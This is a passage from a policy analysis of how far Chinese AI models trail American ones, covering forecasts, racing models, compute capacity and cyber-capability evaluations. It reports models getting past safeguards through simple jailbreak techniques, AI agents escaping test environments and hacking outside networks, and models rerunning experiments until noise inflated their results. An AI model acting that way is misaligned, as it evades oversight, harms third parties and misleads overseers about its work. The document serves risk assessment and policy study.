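With Gundlach and colleagues' growth rates, the meek developer reaches in year ten the amount of effective computing that the frontier developer had in about year five. Its lag grows by almost six months a year, even while the difference in loss disappears. Whether the meek developer is catching up can therefore depend on whether the gap is measured in loss or in months.

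Chinese developers' budgets grow, so they are not meek in this sense. If their effective computing also grew 14-fold a year but stayed at a tenth of the American level, they would trail by log(10)/log(14) years, or about 10.5 months. The actual average lag is seven months, which corresponds to having about a fifth of the American level. Distillation, efficiency and other advantages would then be worth roughly a doubling of Chinese developers' chips. This estimate is rough because the growth rates come from older data and the tenfold figure comes from only a few companies.

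Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls can preserve a lead in abilities without an upper limit, but that they only delay the follower in abilities with one, such as reliably reproducing a known software flaw.

### Forecasts of the lag

| Forecast | Made in | Prediction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| scaling01, old Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | China overtakes the US in late 2027 | Not due; the gap is much wider on the new index |
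| scaling01, ECI trend lines | July 2026 | China matches Claude Mythos Preview around March 2027 and never overtakes the US | Not due |
| Epoch AI | April 2026 | Gap unlikely to narrow much for two to three years | Not due; narrowed by September on the ECI |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | US lead of 12 to 24 months in 2028 if it closes loopholes, a few months if not | Not due |

After the November restrictions, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the possibility of a lag of up to nine months. In the catch-up model, c would have to fall from 1.7 to 1.3 for a nine-month lag to last, which is plausible if Moonshot's releases become half as frequent.

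Anthropic's forecast requires a much larger fall in c. For the lag to grow from seven months to 12 by the end of 2028, c would have to fall by nearly half straight away. A 24-month lag would require a fall of about seven-eighths, so Chinese developers would have to lose almost all their ability to copy. That looks unlikely even on Anthropic's own account of how China keeps up. Anthropic would also benefit from the policies it recommends.

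scaling01's two forecasts start from the same models and disagree because they use different indexes. The old Artificial Analysis index also produced a forecast that Moonshot would overtake Anthropic in February 2027. On the new version of the index, Moonshot's best model trailed Anthropic's by 18 points in early December, so that now looks very unlikely.

The ECI forecast may have underestimated Moonshot's pace. It had Moonshot matching Mythos Preview on 23 December 2026, with a 90 per cent range starting on 7 November. By 4 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5, which is about as strong as Mythos Preview, on Raschka's index. A different index can't show whether the ECI forecast was wrong, but the result suggests that Moonshot was ahead of the forecast before the new chip rule.

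Most forecasts of the lag have not yet reached their target dates, but Epoch AI's September score for Kimi K3 was only 1.8 points above scaling01's provisional short-range estimate and within its margin of error. Part of the difference came from changes to the index, since Fable 5's score also rose, from 160 to 162.5.

Older predictions did worse. The forum post *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* collects confident statements that China lacked the resources or the interest to compete, or that no country outside the West posed an appreciable risk. Ding and his co-authors judged that Chinese language models trailed by years, which also looks wrong now. These forecasters underestimated how fast a follower can copy. Scaling01 made the opposite mistake when extrapolating from the old index, treating a few months of fast catch-up as permanent, although a follower that mostly copies slows down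 as the gap closes.

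## What does the spread of capability mean for deployment risk?

A country that catches up by copying gets dangerous abilities along with useful ones. Deployment risk, the chance that AI systems in use will cause harm, depends partly on abilities such as breaking into computer networks. A model can be good enough at this to be dangerous without being the best. A best-lab measure shows when the first developer reaches that level, but not how many have reached it since or how carefully they handle their models.

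### Counting developers past a threshold

Suppose every developer past a dangerous threshold has the same chance p, each year, of causing a serious accident or letting someone misuse its model. If the developers' failures are independent, the chance that at least one of n developers fails is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the chance that all of them avoid failure. If p is 5 per cent, three developers give a 14 per cent chance of at least one failure, and twelve give 46 per cent. Depth therefore has a cost, since a country with more chances of a breakthrough also has more chances of an accident.

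Some developers are more careful than others. Suppose three each have a 1 per cent chance of failing and a fourth has a 20 per cent chance. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99³ × 0.8, or 22 per cent. Halving the risk at all three careful developers lowers it only to 21 per cent, while halving it at the careless one lowers it to 13 per cent.

The number of models past a capability threshold can grow quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report scores on a cybersecurity-only version of the ECI in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (162) and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (165) both passed 160 in April 2026. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai announced in mid-August, scored 160. CAISI had noted growing depth in China's AI sector in November 2025, when it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

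### Shared models and shared flaws

The formula overstates the chance of at least one failure if developers share weaknesses. In the extreme case, twelve developers all build on one model, and the only danger is a 5 per cent chance that this model has a serious flaw. The chance of at least one failure is then 5 per cent instead of 46 per cent, but if one developer fails, all twelve do.

In a less extreme case, each developer still has a 5 per cent risk, about half of it from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes. The chance of at least one failure is then about 29 per cent. The chance that all twelve fail at once is at least 2.5 per cent, compared with practically zero if the failures were independent. The expected number of failures is 0.6 in every case. Shared flaws therefore make accidents rarer but larger, which is worse if they overwhelm the people who have to respond.

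Chinese developers reuse one another's published methods, and several may have trained on answers from the same American models, a practice called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's model is weaker at hacking than at other tasks. If several developers distilled the same model, their models may share weaknesses.

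By contrast, counting developers understates the risk from open-weight models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, n should include everyone who can run it. If 1,000 groups each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing serious harm with it, the chance that at least one did so would be 63 per cent. One open-weight developer past the threshold could therefore add more risk than several closed ones.

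### Hacking is the best-measured case

Several organisations have measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed models at hacking. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 separate tasks, ranging from novice to expert difficulty, and on a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

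Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on the separate tasks and one released just under seven months earlier on the network attack. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at hacking, but level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, on overall capability. GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the frontier at hacking, a dangerous skill, than its overall score suggested.

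Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a slightly longer lag for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Their article came out on 16 October (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*), and they counted back from that month, whereas AISI counted from one model's release to the other's. Counting from GLM-5.3's announcement in August gives four to five months, so the two estimates are closer than they seem. A separate Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks, reported by The Decoder, put open models about 5.7 months behind.

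A lag of a few months is a large difference in a field that moves this fast. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February estimate that the length of hacking task a frontier model can complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks a little over half as long, and one seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long. Newer models have improved faster than the estimated rate, so the difference may now be larger.

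Price partly makes up for this. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 attempts with the DeepSeek model for each attempt with the Claude model.

#### The Kimi K3 assessment

In July 2026 the British institute and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before the company released its weights.

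| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps completed in the 32-step network attack (average) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks (%) | 32 | 24 | – |
| ExploitBench tasks where the model gained full control | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 (average) |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it to do so.

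An attacker using a model that succeeds one time in ten would need about 22 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with three for a model that succeeds six times in ten. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real network, failed attempts could alert someone. The one-in-ten figure is also very uncertain, because one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from less than 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

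K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work, and Moonshot later published the model's weights, as TechInformed reported. The evaluators switched off the American models' main safeguards to measure what those models could do, but the public versions have them on. An ordinary criminal therefore has to choose between an open K3 and a stronger model that may refuse, so the gap in usefulness for crime is smaller than the gap in capability.

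### Why dangerous abilities spread

Dangerous abilities would spread even if every developer kept its weights private. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with a simple model of what a training budget buys:

performance = f(h(i))

Here i is the money spent on computing, h converts money into computing power, and f converts computing power into performance. Better chips raise h and better algorithms raise f. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of these improvements. In the access effect, a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more organisations can reach it. In the performance effect, the same budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders reach new abilities first.

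For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8 times a year. At that rate, and with constant budgets, a developer with a seventh of the leader's budget would match the leader's present performance about 18 months later. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, which is roughly the same ratio. The measured lags in hacking are much shorter, so falling costs can't be the only reason Chinese developers keep up. Distillation, published methods and growing budgets probably explain much of the difference.

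Pilz and colleagues also note that some dangerous abilities may need little computing. An early version of the protein model AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the computing used for OpenAI's GPT-3, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. Watching only the largest developers would miss such a tool.

### The lag as time to prepare

The lag gives defenders time to act before an ability becomes widely available. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who work for Anthropic, considered GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks, so the defenders' head start lasted four to five months.

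How much protection that gives depends on how fast organisations repair their systems. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable systems get fixed every h months. The table shows the percentage still vulnerable when an open-weight model catches up.

| Time to fix half of the systems | Four-month lag | Seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40 | 20 |
| 6 months | 63 | 45 |

With either lag, doubling the speed of repairs protects more systems than delaying the open-weight model by three months. Governments can also influence repairs more directly than they can influence a foreign developer's releases. In June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called for action on this, warning that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks (Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*).

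Publishing a fix can create a danger because it shows attackers where the flaw was. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test on Firefox, which has more than 200 million users. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each, from fixes that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Finding flaws early helps only if users receive the fixes before attackers can use them to build attacks.

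Nathan Lambert thinks people exaggerated the danger from open-weight models. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 had reached the feared threshold and that there was little public evidence of much having changed. Lambert thought that even if Claude Mythos had accidentally been released with open weights, attacks would have increased but risk would not have jumped suddenly. He first wrote this before "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, and afterwards he largely stood by it but was nervous. The disclosures are hard to interpret because defenders who find and report flaws add to the count just as attackers do. Lambert also notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

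His argument concerns software, where people can fix flaws. Pilz and colleagues warn that biology may heavily favour attackers, since even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped to design. A lag of a few months would help much less in biology.

### Does competition make developers less careful?

The threshold formula treats p as fixed, but developers may take more risks when they have more rivals or closer ones. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

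When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, but when it is small, a weak team can win by taking risks. The model also includes enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, all choose the same s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if it wins, ε/n. The two balance when

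s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. With more teams, each has less chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks.

The results change if teams know more. The table shows the chance of disaster in per cent, calculated using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with e = 0.5.

| What each team knows | Skill matters little (μ = 1), 2 teams | Skill matters little, 5 teams | Skill matters a lot (μ = 6), 2 teams | Skill matters a lot, 5 teams |
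|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Only its own capability | 56 | 72 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Everyone's capability | 42 | 67 | 8.1 | 18.7 |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to be the strongest of five.

When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

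s = Δ / e

With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives s = 0.8, or a 20 per cent chance of disaster if that team wins. Halving the lead to 0.2 raises the chance to 60 per cent. With n teams, the average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1), so adding teams tends to shrink the lead.

The case where everyone's capability is public is probably the closest to reality, because AI developers publish benchmark scores, although some capability is hidden in unreleased models. Comparing only the best American and Chinese models would miss much of the pressure in this model, because the leader's nearest rival is often in the same country. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were less than a point apart on the ECI, while the best Chinese model was five points behind.

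The model is too simple to predict actual risk, because it has a single finish line, only the winner can cause a disaster, and safety always slows a team down. In practice, better safeguards may help a company sell AI to banks or hospitals. But the model suggests that the threshold formula may understate the effect of more developers. If competition raised p from 5 to 10 per cent as the number of developers grew from three to twelve, the chance of at least one failure would be 72 per cent instead of 46.

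### How careful are the developers?

The best independent evidence on developers' safety practice comes from tests of individual models, which cover only part of what a company does. In one such test, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

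| Model | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Occasionally refused hacking tasks, but a few repeated requests were enough |
| GLM-5.2 | SaferAI | Refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Mixed performance on safeguards and security |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Safeguards did not prevent hacking work |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic | Simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of tests |
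| Claude models | Anthropic | The same techniques did not succeed |

The last two rows are weaker evidence than the others because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and tested its own safeguards. The independent results also show weak safeguards on each of the Chinese models.

Part of the difference comes from how the companies release their models. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, ban users and improve the safeguards after release. AISI explains that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. Refusal training still works at first, but anyone with the weights can often reverse it. An open-weight developer would therefore have weaker protection against misuse than an equally careful closed one.

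As a precaution, Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks to evaluate GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register permanently for their models that are most capable at hacking (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Defenders had longer with Mythos Preview, at four to five months.

These tests cover only Chinese open-weight models and closed models from leading American developers, so they can't separate the effects of nationality, rank and release policy. Trailing American developers also publish weights. Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December, and Raschka found that the model matched the general score of Claude Fable 5, from June. To find out whether Chinese developers are less careful, a tester would need to compare Ergo with a Chinese open-weight model of similar capability.

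### Slow adoption delays harm and defence

Users affect deployment risk as much as developers do. A firm that hasn't connected an AI agent to its accounts can't lose money through the agent's mistakes. Only about a fifth of American firms reported using AI in early 2026, so most hadn't yet exposed themselves to this kind of accident and will have time to learn from early adopters.

Slow adoption gives no such protection against other people's AI. A hospital that uses no AI can still be the victim of an AI-assisted attack, and it will be slower to find its own weaknesses without AI to look for them. Almost every organisation has to act for defence to work, because one capable user is enough for an attack. Small firms adopt AI more slowly than large ones, so they may be the least protected. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous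 AI against several government organisations in one Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen does cyber security consulting, so it has a commercial interest in the threat.

Developers and users in one country can also create risk for other countries. American firms run Chinese open-weight models, and attackers anywhere can download them. A count of careless developers in China therefore reflects risk to other countries as well as to China.

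### Danger at the strongest labs

Some of the most alarming incidents have involved the strongest developers. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, found previously unknown flaws and broke into the working network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) recounts that Anthropic also disclosed cases of its agents escaping tests and hacking outside systems. Independent researchers found a similar escape by Kimi K3, so such accidents aren't limited to the leading developers.

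These accidents happened during testing, so a count of released models doesn't measure that risk. New abilities can also appear suddenly. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in hacking ability, so anyone who relied on that trend to plan would have been about seven months late.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments can address the most severe risks, at least for a time, by overseeing the developers that spend most on computing. Their argument is persuasive for dangers that need the newest abilities, such as a model that evades its developer's control. This oversight works less well once other developers reach the same ability. For example, a regulator watching only OpenAI and Anthropic would have seen Mythos Preview in April but would have had no control over GLM-5.3 in August.

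The right division of attention between the leading developer and its followers depends on how much worse an accident at the leader would be. Suppose the leader has a 10 per cent chance of a serious accident each year and ten followers have a 2 per cent chance each. The chance of at least one accident among the followers is then about 18 per cent, higher than the leader's. But if an accident at the leader would do five times as much harm, the leader accounts for about 70 per cent of the expected harm. If it would do twice as much, the leader and the followers account for equal shares. Nobody has measured these probabilities or the difference in harm, and there have been too few incidents to estimate them.

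## Which strategic forecasts change when the whole distribution is counted?

Forecasters often try to use the lag between the best American and Chinese models to predict which country will reach a new ability first, how much work each country can do with AI, how much each economy will gain, and how great the risk of accidents is. Each of these four questions calls for a different statistic.

| Question | Statistic | United States | China |
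|---|---|---|---|
| Who will reach a new ability first? | Best developer, including unreleased models | First on every general index | One to eight months behind |
| How much AI work can the country run? | Total computing power | 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 | About 10% |
| How much will AI add to economic growth? | Share of output in firms that use AI well | Firms that use AI at all employ 32% of workers | No comparable survey |
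| How likely is a serious accident? | Least careful developer past a dangerous threshold | Leading developers have stronger safeguards; trailing ones largely untested | Weak safeguards on several leading models |

The growth figures are the weakest, because the two countries' surveys differ in who is surveyed and what counts as use. The McKinsey survey found almost equal use at work, at 56 per cent of respondents in Greater China and 57 per cent in North America, so it gives no evidence that Chinese workers use AI more. CSIS reports that 25 per cent in Greater China and 15 per cent in North America used AI regularly for work, but these are probably people who used it only for work. Adding the 31 and 42 per cent who used it for both work and personal purposes gives the survey's totals.

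On accident risk, Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Those American models came from leading developers, so models from the least careful American developer may do much worse.

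### How a small lead could grow

The best argument for watching only the strongest developer is that AI may speed up AI research. The developer with the best model would then improve fastest, and a lead of a few months could become decisive.

In a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider AI 2027 the most detailed public account of this view. AI 2027 is a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The key number is a multiplier, the ratio of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress with AI's help to its progress without it. The multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to about 4 in spring 2027, when AI overtakes the best human programmers, and to about 50 by that autumn. DeepCent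 stays close partly because Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models.

A simple formula shows how demanding these numbers are. If AI does a fraction a of the research work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research speeds up by

1 / (1 − a)

AI would have to do 75 per cent of the work for a multiplier of 4, and 98 per cent for a multiplier of 50. Automating the last few tasks that need people therefore raises the multiplier more than automating all the earlier ones.

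Whether the leader pulls away also depends on what the follower can do. Suppose the follower is four months behind when the leader's AI becomes good enough to quadruple the leader's research speed. The table shows their positions 16 months later, with the gap in months of progress at the old speed and the lag in calendar months.

| Assumption about the follower | Gap in capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
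| Quadruples its own speed on reaching the same level | 16 | 4 |
| Only doubles its speed on reaching the same level | 40 | 10 |
| Can use the leader's AI from the start | 4 | 1 |

With equal resources, the follower still trails by four months, but those months now contain four times as much progress. The lag grows only if the follower gets a smaller boost, for example because it has too few chips to run many AI researchers or test their ideas. If the leader sells its best model to everyone, the follower gets the boost early and the lag shrinks. Anthropic says that Chinese developers already use American models as research tools. A forecast based on feedback therefore requires information about the leader's best private model and the follower's computing power, which the lag between released models doesn't provide.

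Sarma and colleagues also describe Tom Davidson's 2023 model, in which AI takes over research tasks gradually. Under many assumptions, AI goes from slightly speeding up research to being able to replace researchers in a few years rather than decades. The result depends mainly on how quickly AI takes over tasks and how many it can eventually do. Both are very uncertain, and nobody has systematically replicated the model.

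### Evidence of feedback in 2026

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the research while people remained involved.

Writing code is only part of research, so AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its research much. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share rose from 25 per cent in October 2024 to 50 per cent by autumn 2025 before reaching 75 per cent. It also reports that AI agents and developers together completed one complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier. If coding took a fifth of a researcher's time and AI made it six times faster, the whole job would still take 0.8 + 0.2/6, or 83 per cent, of the original time, a speed-up of about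 1.2 times.

Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs without people.

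The two statements can both be true, and neither gives a multiplier. The October report concerned Argon, the first of the four models, and addressed the whole research process. Kavukcuoglu spoke after three more releases and described one contribution to them. Google also has reason to emphasize low acceleration in a safety report, to reassure readers, and high acceleration in a financial press interview, to impress them.

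An independent test suggests that AI still struggles to do a whole research project alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether two models could invent a new training technique, giving each 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The benchmark was a technique from a recent paper that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the paper's improvement after adjusting for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments until random variation made their results look better.

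Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still did not match its results, so both coming up with an idea and carrying it out were hard. This was an early trial with a single technique, and Owen and Bye think the models did far better than models from a year earlier would have. A company's researchers also work alongside AI, which is an easier way to gain speed than having AI work alone.

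The strongest evidence for acceleration is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at perhaps twice their earlier rate by the end of October. If AI's help caused all of that, the multiplier would be about 2, but more chips and more staff probably caused some of it. The evidence of 2026 therefore fits the multiplier of 1.5 with which AI 2027 begins, but it can't show whether the multiplier will reach 4. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed. Some expected AI to automate research fully and progress to accelerate sharply, while others thought AI was an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

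### The amount of AI a country can run

Lennart Heim argued in a 2025 RAND commentary that the gap in computing power matters more than the gap between models. He thought Chinese models could match American ones and the United States would still be able to serve more users and run more AI agents, because computing power is needed to use models as well as to train them.

A rough way to write this is

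AI work = computing power available for use / computing power per task

According to Epoch AI's figures, the United States' share of the world's AI computing power since 2022 is 7.2 times China's. Because the United States has a quarter of China's population, it has nearly 30 times as much AI computing power per person.

The ratio of 7.2 can be converted into a time lag. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If China's capacity grew at the same rate, it would trail America's by log(7.2)/log(4.6) years, or between 15 and 16 months, which is far longer than the lag between the best models. The capacity lag would fall to about ten months if Chinese models needed half as much computing per task.

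Chan gives some reasons to think that Chinese models need less computing power. Many activate only part of the model for each piece of text, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking stores its parameters as low-precision numbers, which take less work to process. American developers use similar techniques, so the advantage may be smaller than Chinese prices suggest.

Epoch AI also estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest American site. Like a measure of the best labs, this comparison covers only the top sites. It matters for a single very large training run, but a country can run AI agents in many smaller data centres. China's total computing capacity is 14 per cent of America's, about twice the share that the comparison of individual sites implies.

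The gap could widen further. Chan reports that Alibaba plans to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. But Chinese chip factories aim to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a year within two years. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei's computing output will fall from 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 per cent in 2027. That forecast is hard to reconcile with the factories' plans, because if Huawei's output rose as fast as they intend, Nvidia's would have to grow tenfold for Huawei's share to halve.

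Electricity limits the United States more than China. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and in four years it has added as much as the entire American grid has, according to Chan. If China had enough chips, it could probably power new data centres sooner than the United States could.

Capacity is also an imperfect measure. American data centres serve foreign customers too, so not all of their output is available to the American economy, although the government could redirect it in an emergency. Extra capacity lets a weaker model make more attempts, but this helps only with tasks that it sometimes solves and where someone can tell which attempts worked. Kimi K3, for example, never gained full control on a hacking test where the strongest American models did so in about half the tasks.

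### Slow diffusion and the two national strategies

In the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that its effects will come only as fast as organisations can change. Sarma and colleagues list the obstacles that people with this view expect, including regulation, manufacturing, the cost of reorganising firms and political opposition. Someone can therefore expect very capable AI soon but expect the economy to change only in the 2040s or later.

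In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Part of the 69-year difference comes from how the survey worded the questions, so it is weak evidence about how long diffusion takes.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a lead of a few months between models has little effect on growth. In an invented example, the leader's model raises a firm's productivity by 10 per cent and the follower's raises it by 9 per cent. If AI is used by firms producing 20 per cent of output in the leading country and 30 per cent in the other, national productivity rises by 2 per cent in the leading country and 2.7 per cent in the other. Ding's theory of great powers relies on the same effect.

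The argument that AI spreads slowly is weakest for AI research itself. The share of Google's code written by AI tripled in a couple of years, and an AI company has few of the obstacles that slow down a hospital or a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about most of the economy even if AI 2027 is right about the laboratories. The two camps disagree most about whether fast progress inside a few companies can affect everyone else before they have adapted.

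JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the United States as betting that frontier capability will become an unassailable strategic advantage, and China as betting that wide adoption, low-cost models and AI built into physical systems will matter more. It compares the countries on seven dimensions, including energy, finance and military use, and concludes that the United States leads overall but that China is gaining where changes are hardest to reverse. These are the analysts' qualitative judgements and are not based on a published formula.

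Neither bet has clearly succeeded. The American bet depends on new abilities staying exclusive long enough to be useful, but four to five months after Claude Mythos Preview, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was comparable to it at building cyber attacks. The Chinese bet depends on adoption raising productivity, and many Chinese firms have so far been disappointed with their returns.

The contrast between an American focus on the frontier and a Chinese focus on diffusion is also too simple. China's 2017 plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which is a frontier goal, and Microsoft estimates that a larger share of working-age people use AI in the United States than in China. American economic growth already depends on building AI capacity. CSIS reports that without investment in information-processing equipment and software, growth in the first half of 2025 would have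 been 0.1 per cent. If investors lose patience before firms see returns, the United States could lose some of its advantage in computing power and, later, in models.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic published a forecast in May 2026 of two futures that differ mainly in how far the best American models lead the best Chinese ones. In the first, the American government closes the loopholes in its chip controls and stops distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and China doesn't match that year's breakthroughs until 2029 or 2030. American AI spreads around the world and drives unprecedented growth. In the second, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then gains more from AI than the United States, because it adopts AI faster at home and sells cheap systems abroad.

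In its forecast, Anthropic names four fronts of competition (intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience). It calls intelligence the most important but accepts that fast Chinese adoption could outweigh weaker models. Each conclusion in the forecast can therefore be checked separately, using the statistic that fits it.

| Anthropic's conclusion | Statistic that tests it | Result |
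|---|---|---|
| A long lead lets democracies use new abilities first | Best developer | Holds |
| A long lead gives defenders time to repair systems | Best open-weight model from any country | Holds only if American developers also withhold weights |
| A long lead makes developers more careful | Lead of the first developer over the second | Mostly fails |
| American AI drives unprecedented growth by 2028 | Typical firms | Doubtful |
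| China gains the advantage by adopting faster | Typical firms and total capacity | Plausible for light use, doubtful for heavy use |
| China wins customers in poorer countries | Total capacity and price | Plausible |

The best-lab measure works best for the first conclusion. With Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese developer had built an equally strong model first, the Chinese government could have searched the same software for flaws to exploit. Anthropic goes further and says that a government could field new military capabilities within weeks. That is plausible for finding software flaws, which a few people can do with one model, but much less plausible for drone swarms, which need equipment, training and new tactics.

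How much time defenders have to fix vulnerable systems depends on who publishes model weights. If organisations fix half of their remaining vulnerable systems every six months, 63 per cent would still be vulnerable after a four-month lead, 25 per cent after 12 months and 6 per cent after 24 months. But an attacker can use an American open-weight model as easily as a Chinese one. If Amazon's Ergo is as close to the frontier in hacking as it is on Raschka's general index, defenders would have about six months, however far behind China was.

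Anthropic also argues that a close race with China would push companies to release models without enough testing. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, the leader's caution depends on its nearest rival, and that rival is usually American. Anthropic's favourable scenario still has several American developers at the frontier, so it removes the pressure from China but not from domestic rivals. The argument is stronger for governments, which may hesitate to regulate their own companies if they fear falling behind another country.

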